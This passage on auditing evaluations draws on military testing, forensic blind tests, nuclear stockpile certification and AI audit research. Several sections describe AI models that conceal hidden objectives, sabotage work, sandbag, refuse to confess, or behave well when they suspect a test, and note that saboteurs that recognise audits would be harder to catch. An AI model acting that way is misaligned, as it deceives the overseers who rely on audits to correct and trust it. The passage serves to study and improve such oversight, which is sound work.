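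By all 12 of their measures, their curves predicted results on unseen groups of tasks better than the straight line did. Much of the gain came from systems with horizons between two and 15 minutes, and for most individual systems the gain was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The evidence for the new curves therefore comes from the combined results, and it provides little information about any one system's horizon.

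The reanalysis does not undermine the overall trend. Nguyen and Fithian estimated each system's ability without converting it to minutes, and their estimates, once rescaled, matched METR's horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996). METR's chart is a good record of progress on these tasks, but the ratio between two horizons in the flat stretch is a poor measure of how much AI improved. For the strongest systems, the old and new curves nearly coincide. But the longest available tasks take a person about 30 hours, and nobody knows whether the link stays straight beyond that. Another flat stretch would make progress look faster, and a steep one would make it look slower.

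Human time is also a less useful scale in some other fields. METR found that it correlated little with AI success on video-understanding tasks, and other researchers found that it predicted success poorly across a wide range of economically relevant work. An auditor should therefore check whether human time predicts AI success in a field, such as law or robotics, before using a time horizon there.

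Nguyen and Fithian assumed that METR's tasks represent real work, and their analysis could not test that assumption. Every task came with instructions and an automated scorer, so the results cannot show how a system would handle a vague request or whether a project's maintainers would accept its code. Any feature that all the tests share becomes part of the estimated ability. If the Army announces every exercise in advance, the results of five exercises may agree closely, but they show only which battalions are ready when warned. Similarly, if a model behaves well whenever it suspects a test, a dozen safety tests may all indicate that it is safe. Another test of the same kind would make that conclusion look stronger, but a sample of the model's behavior in real use could show that it is wrong.

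## Testing the evaluation on cases with known answers

An auditor who can't find out the right answers to an evaluator's existing cases can add planted cases, which are test cases whose correct answers the auditor knows from having made them. To check the people who inspect a battalion's vehicles, an auditor could disable the radios in six of 20 vehicles the night before an inspection. To check an AI evaluator, an auditor could train a model to put security holes in certain code and submit that model along with ordinary ones.

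Suppose the inspectors report faulty radios in five of the six sabotaged vehicles and two of the 14 sound ones. Their miss rate is one in six, or 17 percent, and their false alarm rate is two in 14, or 14 percent. The sound vehicles matter as much as the sabotaged ones, because an inspector who reported every radio as faulty would never miss a fault, and only the sound vehicles would reveal the errors.

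### Announced and blind tests

Laboratories that test blood or crime evidence routinely receive samples with known answers, but they usually know which samples are tests. To measure the effect of this knowledge, Parsons, Reilly and colleagues (2001), in *Evaluation of Blood Lead Proficiency Testing*, sent portions of the same blood to up to 42 certified laboratories both as an announced test and disguised as an ordinary patient's sample. The laboratories got 4.5 percent of results unacceptably wrong when the test was announced and 17.7 percent when it was disguised.

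Seven of the 22 laboratories in the first phase passed the announced test but would have failed on their disguised samples. Parsons and colleagues concluded that about 60 percent of laboratories took special care with announced samples, though most of the differences were too small to matter clinically. Auditors who want to measure a laboratory's usual performance therefore have to disguise the samples, because an announced test shows how well the laboratory can do when it tries.

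Disguising a test as a real case takes work. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes blind tests at the Houston Forensic Science Center in six areas, including toxicology and fingerprints. For firearms, staff who don't do the examinations fire guns, including some that the police were going to destroy. They can mark the bullets with ink that shows only under ultraviolet light, and they package everything the way the police do. The examiners then try to work out which bullets and cartridge cases came from the same gun.

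*Blind testing in firearms* (Neuman, Hundl and colleagues, 2022) reports on 51 blind test cases with known answers between 2015 and 2021. The examiners never matched items from different guns or ruled out a match between items from the same gun, but they answered "inconclusive" in 40.3 percent of comparisons. When the items came from different guns, they answered "inconclusive" in 106 of 143 comparisons and ruled out a match in only about a quarter.

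The laboratory counts an inconclusive answer as satisfactory if the evidence was too poor to support a firm one. This is reasonable because forcing examiners to choose would cause errors. But an evaluator could also keep a perfect record by declining to answer anything difficult, so an auditor should report inconclusive answers separately from hits and misses. The 40.3 percent figure doesn't estimate the rate in ordinary work, because the laboratory deliberately made many of its planted cases hard.

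### How much a clean record proves

If an evaluator misses a share m of flawed cases, and the cases are independent, the chance of catching all n planted flaws is (1 − m)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 percent gives the highest miss rate that is still consistent with a clean record at 95 percent confidence:

m = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Planted flaws, none missed | The true miss rate could be as high as |
|---|---|
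| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 59 | 5.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |

A single miss weakens the result considerably. With one miss in 30 cases, the true miss rate could be as high as about 15 percent. Bringing that upper limit down to 1 percent takes 473 cases if the evaluator misses one, compared with 299 if it misses none.

The cases also have to be independent. With no wrong matches or exclusions in 51 cases, up to 5.7 percent of similar cases in Houston could still contain one. Counting the 529 comparisons between items from the same gun or different guns instead would lower the limit to 0.6 percent, which would be misleading because comparisons within a case share the same bullets and examiners. Likewise, 299 models with slight variations of one hidden flaw would mostly show how well an evaluator finds that flaw.

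Even with precise miss and false alarm rates, a decision-maker can't work out how likely a cleared model is to have a flaw without knowing how common flaws are. Suppose an evaluator misses 10 percent of flawed models and wrongly flags 10 percent of sound ones. If 5 percent of all models are flawed, about 0.6 percent of the cleared ones will be flawed, but if half of all models are flawed, 10 percent of the cleared ones will be. Testing on planted cases doesn't measure how common natural flaws are, because the auditor decides how many of the planted cases have flaws.

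### Auditing a model with a hidden objective

Marks and colleagues (2025) applied the method to AI in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a model to pursue the approval of reward models, which are automated graders used in training, and to conceal this objective. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it, and three found the objective. One technique that helped was the sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into patterns that people can label.

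Three successes out of four are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from 19 to 99 percent. All four teams examined the same model, so the result is weak evidence about other flaws. No team could try again with different tools, because it would already know the answer.

AI investigators can repeat the exercise from the same starting point as often as an auditor likes. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, a single AI agent found the hidden objective 13 percent of the time. Interpretability tools (which examine a model's internals) and a search of the model's training data were key to success. Pooling the findings of many agents raised the rate to 42 percent. Four independent agents would have about a 43 percent chance of at least one success, so either the agents tended to make the same mistakes or the pooling step often failed to recognise the right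 answer. Anthropic had also used this game to develop the agents, which may have inflated the results.

In January 2026, Anthropic tested a light version of the audit it runs before releasing its own models. The test used three models trained to sabotage the company's work, mixed with two benign ones (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026, *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*). An automated agent produced about 2,100 test conversations per audit, and a researcher who does the same job in real audits had two hours to review the results. The researcher classified all five models correctly, which random guessing would have a 1 in 32 chance of doing.

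The automated agent's report and average scores revealed only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had recorded clear sabotage by the other two, but those examples were hard to spot among thousands of conversations in which even the benign models sometimes misbehaved. The researcher found them by reading the conversations with the most worrying scores. An auditor who checked only whether the agent had collected the evidence would not have noticed that its report and averages missed two saboteurs.

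The saboteurs were also easy to catch because nobody had trained them to hide what they were doing. Treutlein and colleagues warn that subtler saboteurs, or ones that recognised the audit as a test, would be harder to catch. The audit caught all three saboteurs, but a sample that small is consistent with a miss rate of up to 63 percent, even for models as careless as these.

### Which tools help

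Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, built a much larger collection of 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user, inventing citations or quietly favouring Russia's interests. They planted each behaviour by training on either conversations that showed it or invented documents that described it. They then trained each model not to confess, using one of two methods, which makes four models for each behaviour.

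An AI investigator examined every model 16 times with each set of tools and then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. It succeeded if any guess was right.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion without the chat format, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| Making the model write the user's messages, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Writing the start of the model's answer, with a helper model | 51.6% |
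| Summaries from an automated testing agent | 30.9% |
| Adjusting the model's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

The helper model wrote many varied prompts and ran them all. Without the helper model, the same three techniques did no better than ordinary chat, partly because the investigator used them badly. In two-thirds of the runs that offered text completion, the investigator never tried it. Other tools distracted the investigator. Models adjusted towards honesty often reported faults they didn't have, and the investigator wasted effort on those.

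Interpretability tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on the easiest models, which had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession. On the hardest models, no tool of any kind added more than 2.1 percentage points. A developer who tested a new tool only on the easy models could therefore conclude that it worked when it would do almost nothing on the hardest ones.

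These figures measure hits but not false alarms, because every model in the collection has a planted behaviour and there is no penalty for nine wrong guesses. In practice, an auditor who gave a developer ten findings, at most one of them true, would not be very useful. The collection is also public, so future investigators may have learned about it in training. An investigator that knew the list of 14 behaviours could name any ten without examining the model and include the correct one 71 percent of the time.

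*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) included benign models when testing whether evaluators could detect deliberate underperformance. The evaluators could not do so reliably, and they made both false positives and false negatives. The study had too few models to estimate the error rates.

### Are planted flaws easier to find than natural ones?

Suppose an auditor plants 25 flaws in a system, and the evaluator finds 20 of them along with 12 natural flaws, which nobody planted. If the evaluator finds natural flaws at the same 80 percent rate, the system had 15 of them, and it missed three. If it finds them at only half that rate, the system had 30, and it missed 18. The estimate depends on whether planted and natural flaws are equally easy to find, and there are good reasons to doubt that they are.

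Researchers usually plant a flaw by giving a finished model extra training on one narrow subject. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) compared 33 such models with their originals. The difference in internal activity often revealed the subject, even when the models were reading the first few words of unrelated text. An AI investigator with this information was more than twice as good at identifying the general purpose of the extra training as one that could only chat with the models, and over 30 times better at identifying details. Mixing ordinary text into the training mostly removed the traces.

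In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested the objection more directly. They used seven methods to plant three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, in small models, and adjusted the training so that each quirk showed up about equally often whatever the method. One method was more realistic because it worked the quirk into a stage of the model's original training. An investigator using a tool that describes a model's internal activity in words was right 41.1 percent of the time on average across the trained models, but only 10.8 percent on the realistic ones. Mixing in unrelated data was a less dependable remedy than Minder and colleagues had found. In eight comparisons with this tool, it made the quirk clearly harder to find in two, made it easier in two and made little difference in four.

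This is good evidence that success on conventionally planted flaws can overstate how well a tool would do on natural ones, but it doesn't measure the size of the gap, because even the realistic quirks were planted. The models were also far smaller than the ones companies release, and the investigator could compare them with the original model, which an auditor of a new model may not have.

Planting a flaw can also make it harder to find. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, examined models that other researchers had trained to answer "yes" or "no" according to a secret rule. When asked to explain a decision, these models gave no reason, so an auditor couldn't learn anything by asking. Wang and colleagues retrained 80 of the models by a gentler method, and those that regained the most of their general ability also tended to become easier to read with one of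 the interpretability tools.

In Wang and colleagues' own medical models, those biased by patients' race revealed more about the bias when they had kept more of their medical knowledge, but those biased by gender revealed less when they had kept more of their conversational ability. These are only correlations, but because they run in opposite directions, it is hard to correct for unrealistic planting by lowering every score. Wang and colleagues suggest checking that a planted model still has its original abilities and writes normally, and blending it partly back towards the original if it doesn't.

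*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) tested techniques for eliciting concealed knowledge without planting the concealment. It used Chinese models that already withhold or misstate facts about politically sensitive events. Several techniques worked, but one that had succeeded on planted models failed badly, and none eliminated false answers. Success on planted cases therefore carries over to some real concealment, but not reliably. These models are also an imperfect substitute for models with accidental flaws, because their developers trained them to censor.

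An auditor can plant each flaw in several ways and report the worst result as well as the average. An evaluator that misses flaws with obvious traces will probably miss subtler ones too, so a failure on the obvious flaws is more informative than a success. The auditor can also use natural flaws that were discovered after a model's release, by giving the old version to evaluators who haven't heard about the problem. Those cases are realistic, but they include only flaws that somebody eventually found.

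Neither approach covers flaws that nobody has thought of. An auditor who disables some of a battalion's radios learns how well inspectors find dead radios. The inspectors could find every one and still miss the battalion's real weakness, such as companies that stop passing on orders when they are exhausted.

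## Validating a simulation that replaces the real event

Some systems can't be tested as a whole in their real setting. A country that has stopped nuclear testing can't explode a warhead to see if it works, and an air force can't practise against another country's air defences in peacetime. Engineers instead test whatever parts they can and run a computer model of the whole. An auditor then has to judge whether the model is good enough to replace the real event.

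### Verification, validation and accreditation

The US Department of Defense's *DoD Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation* (2024) defines three checks on a model. Verification determines whether the model matches its developer's description and specifications. Validation determines how accurately it represents the real world for a specific intended use. Accreditation is an official decision that the model is acceptable for that use. For evaluators, accreditation instead means formal recognition of their competence and impartiality.

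Suppose a model predicts whether a ship's missiles will hit an incoming target, and its specification underestimates how much speed a missile loses in a turn. Code that follows the specification exactly will pass verification, but the model will predict some hits that would really be misses, so it is not valid for deciding whether to buy the missile. It may still be valid for teaching sailors how to operate the controls, so an authority could reasonably accredit it for training but not for testing.

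The Department of Defense's *Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation for Operational Test and Evaluation* (2024) adds two rules that would be useful in other fields. The accrediting authority must decide at the start how much uncertainty it will accept, and nobody may validate a model with data used to create, fit or train it. The second rule matters because a model with enough adjustable settings can match almost any set of data. For example, a polynomial with five adjustable numbers can pass exactly through any five measurements of a missile's speed at different times and still be badly wrong about a sixth.

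### Nuclear weapons without nuclear tests

A US moratorium on nuclear tests took effect in 1992. In a 2009 review, the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, examined how the nuclear laboratories assess warheads without testing them. The review's *Overview* describes the evidence that remained: records of past underground tests, experiments that stop short of a self-sustaining chain reaction, computer simulations and the judgement of weapons scientists. Every year, the directors of the Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia laboratories had to tell the Secretary of Energy whether the weapons were safe, reliable and effective, and whether the country needed to resume testing.

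In 2001 the laboratories began using a method called quantification of margins and uncertainties. They identify the critical steps in a nuclear explosion and work out what each needs to succeed. The margin, M, is the amount by which the weapon's expected performance exceeds the requirement. The uncertainty, U, covers possible errors in both figures.

The National Academies give the example of a detonator that needs 100 volts, give or take 5. Engineers design a firing system that supplies 150 volts, give or take 10. The margin is 50 volts and the total uncertainty is 15, so

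M/U = 50 ÷ 15 = 3.3

Even if the firing system supplied only 140 volts and the detonator needed 105, there would be 35 volts to spare. A ratio above 1 means the worst cases don't overlap. The laboratories want a ratio well above 1, because their estimates of the uncertainty may be wrong.

Now suppose that a connector between the firing system and the detonator corrodes over 20 years until it loses 40 volts, and nobody has thought to check it:

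| | As calculated | With the corroded connector |
|---|---|---|
| Voltage reaching the detonator | 140 to 160 | 100 to 120 |
| Voltage needed | 95 to 105 | 95 to 105 |
| Margin | 50 | 10 |
| Uncertainty | 15 | 15 |
| M/U | 3.3 | 0.67 |

Some of these detonators could fail, but the engineers would still report a ratio of 3.3, because the ratio includes only the errors they have estimated. If more precise measurements of new detonators and firing systems cut the estimated uncertainty to 10 volts, the reported ratio would rise to 5, even though the weapon had not improved.

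### What the National Academies found

The National Academies' *Use of the QMU Methodology* calls the method "sound and valuable". It helps the laboratories decide which uncertainties to study first and monitor ageing parts. For example, they can calculate how the ratio falls as the gas in a warhead's gas bottle ages, and replace the bottle before the ratio gets too low. But a few ratios can't convey everything an assessment needs. The laboratories also had not agreed whether U meant one standard deviation or two. If the errors follow a normal curve, a ratio of 2 implies a 2.3 percent chance of failure under the first definition and about 0.003 percent under the second.

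A 90 percent chance of success can also mean two things. If manufacturing differences make one device in ten fail, using two devices raises the chance that at least one works to 99 percent. If the devices are all alike and there is a 10 percent chance that scientists have misunderstood a material in them, a second device doesn't help, because both will work or both will fail. Errors in a simulation's physics are of the second kind, because they affect every warhead of the same design. Running the simulation more often doesn't reduce them.

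The National Academies found many possible sources of such errors. The simulations left out some physical processes and represented others only crudely, and even the best supercomputers couldn't run the most detailed physics models precisely enough. Comparison with experiments was the only way to measure a model's error. Even then, researchers had to rely heavily on expert judgement to estimate how accurate the simulation would be for an experiment that had not yet taken place. A senior Sandia manager quoted in the National Academies' *Evaluation of QMU Methodology* said that measuring uncertainty was still a goal, "not a reality".

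The laboratories often adjusted a simulation's settings to fit a chosen set of data, then estimated its overall error by comparing it with old underground tests. If the same tests are used for both steps, the comparison goes against the Defense Department's rule that a model shouldn't be validated on the data used to fit it. That rule doesn't bind the laboratories, which belong to the Department of Energy, but the reason for it still applies. A fairer check would be to fit the model to some of the old tests and then predict the rest, though this would still be imperfect because the scientists may already know those results.

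#### New designs and a second laboratory

Old tests are most informative about weapons that closely resemble the ones tested. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the stockpile, worried that repeated refurbishments would gradually make warheads less like the tested designs. It proposed a replacement that would be easier to certify, although it too would differ from every tested weapon. The National Academies' *Summary* concludes that the laboratories could in principle certify a new design without nuclear tests if it was close enough to tested ones. It recommends that they find ways to measure closeness. Without such a measure, whether a warhead is close enough depends on its designers' opinion.

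This is one reason to involve a second laboratory. Los Alamos and Livermore both design nuclear explosives, so each can check the other's work. The National Academies considered expanded peer review essential to certifying a new warhead. They thought differences in how the laboratories estimated uncertainty could improve the method, but that they needed common definitions. They also found that the laboratories' lists of critical steps were incomplete. A second laboratory should therefore make its own list from the design and the raw data before it sees the first laboratory's list, because checking the first laboratory's ratios would not reveal a step missing from that list.

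A second laboratory with its own code can find programming mistakes, as the US and UK AI institutes helped Singapore do in 2024. It can also challenge a margin that the designers have overestimated. But if both laboratories rely on the same old tests and leave out the same physical process, they can agree on a wrong answer.

### The F-35's simulated battles

US law requires operational testing, which assesses how a weapon performs under realistic conditions, before the Pentagon approves full-rate production. Testers flew F-35 fighter missions over open-air ranges with 16 emulators of modern air-defence radars. But the ranges could not reproduce the variety and number of threats the aircraft would face against a major military power. The Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, wrote in its report for 2020 that the Joint Simulation Environment was the only place, apart from actual combat, to evaluate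 the F-35 adequately. In this simulator, pilots sit in cockpits and fight simulated enemies while F-35 software runs the simulated aircraft.

According to DOT&E, engineers validated the simulator by comparing the performance of simulated components and of the whole simulated aircraft with flight-test data. Researchers at GTRI, Georgia Tech's research institute, analysed individual systems and sensor fusion, which combines the readings from the aircraft's sensors into one picture. Both checks are important because the software can combine accurate readings wrongly. DOT&E warned that without open-air data for validation, the simulator could give misleading results to military leaders and Congress.

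The F-35 programme office took over the simulation from Lockheed Martin in 2015 and expected it to be ready by the end of 2017. In 2020, engineers were still struggling with how several of its models interacted. After further delays, a "non-traditional" approach to validation and accreditation was recommended in late 2022, according to the aviation news site Alert 5. An auditor would want to know what evidence the new approach added or left out, since a late programme has a strong reason to accept less evidence.

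The simulator was accredited "with limitations" on 1 September 2023. DOT&E's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)* reports that the simulator still had 65 deficiencies, which affected its models of the F-35, the battlefield, and other friendly and enemy systems. The test office reviewed the measures to compensate for them and judged that the testing would be adequate. Pilots then completed all 64 simulated trials that month. Of these, 22 involved defence against cruise missiles, 11 involved defence against aircraft, and 31 combined attacks on enemy aircraft, ground targets and air defences.

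Schmidt (2024), the test office's director, told Congress that the F-35's testing had been adequate to evaluate its missions. The tests included 89 open-air mission trials and 75 live weapon events. The simulator supplied about 42 percent of all mission trials.

#### How much the trials can support

The simulated trials were most useful in conditions that flight tests could not reproduce, but validation was also weakest there. Engineers can use flight tests to measure how an F-35 detects one radar or several, but not to check directly whether its software would still work correctly among far more radars than the range has. They had to assume that the parts would interact in a dense battle as they had modelled them.

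Flight data and the simulation can also agree about enemy weapons when both are wrong. The Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency has the final say on whether a model represents foreign forces accurately, and much of what it knows about them may come from intelligence rather than tests. If the emulators on the range and the enemy models in the simulator rely on the same mistaken report, they will share its error. An auditor should therefore trace where each enemy model's figures came from before counting the agreement as evidence.

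The number of deficiencies doesn't show how much they affected the results, because one faulty model of an enemy radar could change every trial while 30 minor faults in the simulated landscape might change none. For each deficiency, an auditor with access to the classified details should record which trials it could affect and whether it makes the F-35 look better or worse. Rerunning some of the 64 trials after engineers correct the faults would test whether the original results hold.

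DOT&E's *2024 Annual Report* says that the simulator made adequate testing possible and that the test office had championed its development. The office may well be right, but it was judging a tool it had promoted. According to *F-35 Testing Report Reveals Problems with Production Decisions*, by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, the office's overall conclusions about the aircraft were blacked out in the version of the testing report the group obtained, so outsiders can't check them.

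The results also came late. By the end of September 2023, production for the US armed forces had reached 628 aircraft. The simulated trials could inform the Pentagon's approval of full-rate production the following March, but not the earlier decisions to build those aircraft. The aircraft's software keeps changing, and each change can make the simulator out of date. In 2020, DOT&E found that test planners were doing little to collect the flight data needed to validate the simulator for new software releases.

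### The Navy's ageing test ship

A simulation can lose its source of real data. GAO's *Navy Shipbuilding* (January 2026) describes a retired destroyer, the ex-Paul F. Foster, that the US Navy has used since 2006 to test defences against incoming missiles. Operators control the ship remotely, so they can fire at targets at close range without endangering a crew. The Navy uses the results to validate simulations of how its defences would respond to many more attacks than it could stage at sea.

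The ship is nearly 50 years old, counting its earlier service in the fleet, and in poor condition. GAO's auditors saw damage throughout the hull. In some places the metal was too degraded to weld, so workers had covered it with composite patches. Cleaning one tank with low-pressure water blew a hole in it. The ship had last been in dry dock in 2012, and maintenance officials doubted it could keep operating effectively through 2029.

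The Navy had no clear plan for a replacement. It had identified five destroyers that could take over, but in October 2024 the Secretary of the Navy ordered it to keep all five in service longer. Acquisition officials said they had no requirement for a test ship after fiscal year 2029. Test officials told GAO that the need would continue, because missile threats keep changing, simulations still need realistic live data, and tests with a crew aboard remain too dangerous.

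The test officials have the better argument. GAO found that the requirement was missing largely because the Navy expected to finish its current tests by then and it was too early to determine what newer programmes would need. The lack of a requirement therefore doesn't show that simulations can be used without the ship. The Navy only partially agreed with GAO's recommendation that it decide how to maintain this ability to test.

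Better simulations can reduce the need for live tests. Navy officials said that one model had cut live tests by at least half and saved millions of dollars. But building that model took decades of steady funding and extensive data collection. If the Navy loses its test ship, its existing simulations may remain accurate for the missiles and defences it has already tested. Their predictions about a new missile that manoeuvres differently will become harder to trust, and the simulations' output may not reveal the problem.

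### Where the evidence runs out

Confidence in a simulation of an untested event comes from tests of its parts and from theory about how those parts behave together. If both are missing, running the simulation doesn't justify confidence in it. The Department of Defense allows testers with little live data to validate a model's parts and the connections between them separately. Testers may also use physical laws to extend a result to untested conditions if they understand the limitations and estimate the uncertainty. The accrediting authority may have to refuse to accredit the model for conditions without live data.

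Testing the connections takes much more work than testing the parts. A system with 20 parts has 190 pairs that might affect each other, plus larger combinations. Theory can rule out many of those effects. An engineer who knows a wire's resistance and the current through it can calculate the voltage it will lose without testing every possible current. But the calculation will be wrong if the engineer doesn't know that the wire has corroded.

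The same approach gives weaker support to readiness ratings and AI evaluations. An army can measure how well a battalion shoots, repairs vehicles and uses radios, but no physical law predicts how those abilities will combine after three nights without sleep. An AI developer can confirm that the servers in a simulated company network respond as real ones do, but has no established theory to predict whether a model that detects signs of a simulation would behave the same way on a real network.

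## Checking the evaluator's competence, independence and access

Most decision-makers rely on an evaluator's report of tests they never watched, so an auditor has to check who wrote the report, whether they were able to do the work, and what they were free to examine and publish. Contracts, budgets, drafts and refused requests provide much of the evidence.

| Question | What the auditor checks | A reason for doubt |
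|---|---|---|
| Can the evaluator do this work? | Staff experience in the specific field, and results on planted cases | Good programmers are judging a biology test. |
| Who pays, and who can dismiss the evaluator? | Contracts, sources of income, and control of budget and staff | The rated company supplies half of the income. |
| Who chose the scope? | The first and final test plans | A test disappeared after the company objected. |
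| What information was available? | Every request for information, and every refusal | The evaluator never saw the version that the public uses. |
| Who can edit the report? | All drafts and comments | The conclusion changed but the evidence did not. |
| Did unwelcome findings come out? | A list of all evaluations, including unpublished ones | Only favourable reports are public. |

The list in the last row matters because published reports may be unrepresentative. Suppose half of an evaluator's 20 reports are favourable, and its clients allow it to publish nine of those and two of the others. About 82 percent of its public reports will be favourable, and a reader can't tell whether the evaluator is lenient or its clients are selective.

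Without ground truth, an evaluator can rarely show that its past ratings were right, so its track record is hard to judge. In AI, even experience is limited. Davis, Martin and Moon (2026), in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, screened 4,259 documents and found 58 about audits that looked beyond the model to how it works with other software, people and systems. In 65.5 percent of the 58 (given as "over 66%" in the paper's discussion), researchers proposed or outlined an audit method instead of applying an existing one. Nearly 75 percent took an internal approach to auditing, and fewer than 5 percent referred to an established standard. The figures don't cover all AI audits, and the search ended in November 2024. Still, an evaluator who claims to follow standard practice should have to name the standard.

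Money is the most familiar threat to independence. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends that payment never depend on the result, but notes that an evaluator may still soften a report to win the next contract. Other professions treat a client as a threat to independence when it supplies more than 10 or 15 percent of a firm's fees. A firm that audited only leading AI developers would need at least seven clients paying equal fees to stay below 15 percent, and there may not be enough such developers.

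The rated party should still have some say, because it can correct factual errors and may have good reason to remove details that would help an attacker. Brundage and colleagues suggest keeping its objections in the audit record, with the auditors' replies, so readers can see what changed and why.

### The Pentagon's test office

DOT&E, the Pentagon office that judged the F-35 simulator, has strong formal independence. Congress created it in 1983, and it reports directly to the Secretary of Defense and to Congress, not to the military services whose weapons it assesses. But the Secretary can change its staff and budget. On 27 May 2025, Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it to cut its authorized civilian posts from 126 to 30. According to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026), 106 of the 126 were filled at the time.

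Hegseth's memorandum said that an internal review had found redundant and non-essential functions that the law did not require and that slowed weapons delivery. It estimated savings of $300 million a year. In an August letter (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026), critics in Congress wrote that, as of May, the department had given them no analysis to justify the reorganization.

GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) reports that the office had recovered to 45 posts by January 2026, but unevenly. Its cyber programme had nine posts, down from ten before the cut, while the group that oversees land weapons had five, down from 19.

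The number of weapon programmes on the office's oversight list also fell, from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025. It had been between 237 and 266 for the previous four years. According to Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026), GAO found that programmes left the list because they had finished testing, because they had been cancelled or merged, or because the office had decided they no longer needed oversight.

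The drop of 92 overstates the loss of oversight because it includes cancelled programmes, which need none. The office's own decisions to drop programmes need closer checking, because an understaffed office has a reason to conclude that a programme no longer needs watching. An auditor could give former test officials programme files, without saying which programmes the office dropped, and ask which they would have kept.

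The smaller list did not make up for the lost staff. The office had about 2.1 programmes for every authorized civilian post before the cut, 5.8 just after it and 3.8 after the partial recovery. These averages include administrative posts and leave out military staff, but they fit the accounts of the office's action officers, who assess individual programmes. The officers told GAO they had been given more programmes, programmes outside their expertise, or both.

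The reorganization also weakened the office by removing its senior deputy directors, whose rank was roughly equal to a two-star general's and helped them in disagreements with the services. A stoppage on a support contract disrupted access to test data for about two months, because a contractor managed the data. The services may also be able to avoid some oversight by using a faster purchasing route called the middle tier of acquisition, where the office was overseeing only 15 of roughly 110 programmes in February 2026. Action officers worried that the services could use that route to avoid some testing requirements.

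GAO concluded that the office had less capacity to oversee testing. It also reported the action officers' view that troops were now more likely to receive weapons with undocumented shortfalls. The action officers know their workload best, but they also have an interest in getting more colleagues, so their opinion alone would be modest evidence. The staffing figures and the interrupted data access make it more convincing. GAO did not identify a weapon that had reached troops with an undetected problem, but this offers little reassurance because the office now has fewer people to find such problems.

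On 30 July 2026, the office's director, Amy Henninger, restricted access to 25 years of its unclassified annual reports. The department said that adversaries could use AI to combine scattered details into profiles of American vulnerabilities, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon removes decades of weapon test reports from public view* (2026). The concern is plausible, but the law requires an unclassified version of each report with no restrictions on its circulation. POGO found that the old reports were still on the department's website on 17 August, though unlinked, and published copies. The copies limit the damage to the historical record but don't help with future reports. The department could remove details it thinks are dangerous and still publish whether the weapon worked.

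### How outside evaluators get access to AI models

Outside evaluators of AI include METR, government institutes such as AISI, and Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in models. According to Brundage and colleagues, in December 2025 developers took part in outside assessments voluntarily, and most evaluators had the same access as any customer. This black-box access let them send a model questions and read its answers. A select few could test models early. Some government institutes had also tried deeper access, including to models' written reasoning and internal documents. METR had reviewed Anthropic's own report on the risk that its models would commit sabotage.

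Developers and evaluators negotiate the terms of their work in individual contracts, most of which are confidential. Some developers don't name the evaluators they used. A reader who learns that a respected organization tested a model therefore doesn't know whether it chose the tests, how long it had, or whether the developer could block publication. The same organization may also have different rights with different developers. An auditor should ask for the agreement for each evaluation rather than infer its terms from the evaluator's reputation.

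There has been some progress towards common terms. OpenAI has published excerpts from its agreements for testing before release, and the AI Evaluator Forum has written a minimum standard, AEF-1. Under AEF-1, evaluators need at least open-ended access to query the model, enough computing power and time, and freedom over the scope, the methods and the presentation of results. They must also disclose conflicts of interest.

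When a company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to count the refusal against it, as financial auditors do. Otherwise a company could improve its result by withholding the worst evidence.

### Four levels of assurance

Even with good terms, three weeks of testing can't support the same conclusion as three years of inspection. Brundage and colleagues propose that every audit of a leading AI developer state one of four levels of assurance, which describe how far readers can rely on its conclusions:

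| Level | Duration and rough cost | Typical access | What auditors could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Queries to several versions of one system, with safety filters on and off; a few internal documents | Abilities that need sophisticated elicitation; any deliberate concealment |
| 2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Some access to the system's internals; samples of logs; safety documents; staff interviews | Problems in areas they didn't sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
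| 3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models, training data and relevant decisions | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
| 4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident records, unannounced inspections and several independent teams | Entirely new methods of evasion |

The levels measure confidence, not safety. An audit could establish with high assurance that a company's safeguards are terrible.

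The higher levels also cover more of the company. An accurate audit of one system can still mislead readers about its developer. For example, a public chatbot might have excellent safeguards while employees use a more capable model with almost none, or the developer might change a filter the week after the audit. At the second level, auditors check that the system they examined is the one the public uses. At the third, they monitor changes continuously. The third level also requires someone other than the company to pay the auditors.

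When Brundage and colleagues published the proposal in January 2026, only the first level was achievable. They expected the second to become practical by mid-2026 and thought the third and fourth might be possible in 2027 if large investments began soon. They recommend the first level for advanced AI in general and the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

At the first level, auditors mostly rely on what the company tells them, so a good result should reassure only people who already believe the company is honest. This is a serious limitation when a developer has a valuable release at stake, and Brundage and colleagues say that strong incentives to cut corners call for higher levels. Several of them work for organizations that evaluate or certify AI, including METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions, which could gain work if auditing spread. The proposal is still useful because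 it lists what each kind of audit would miss.

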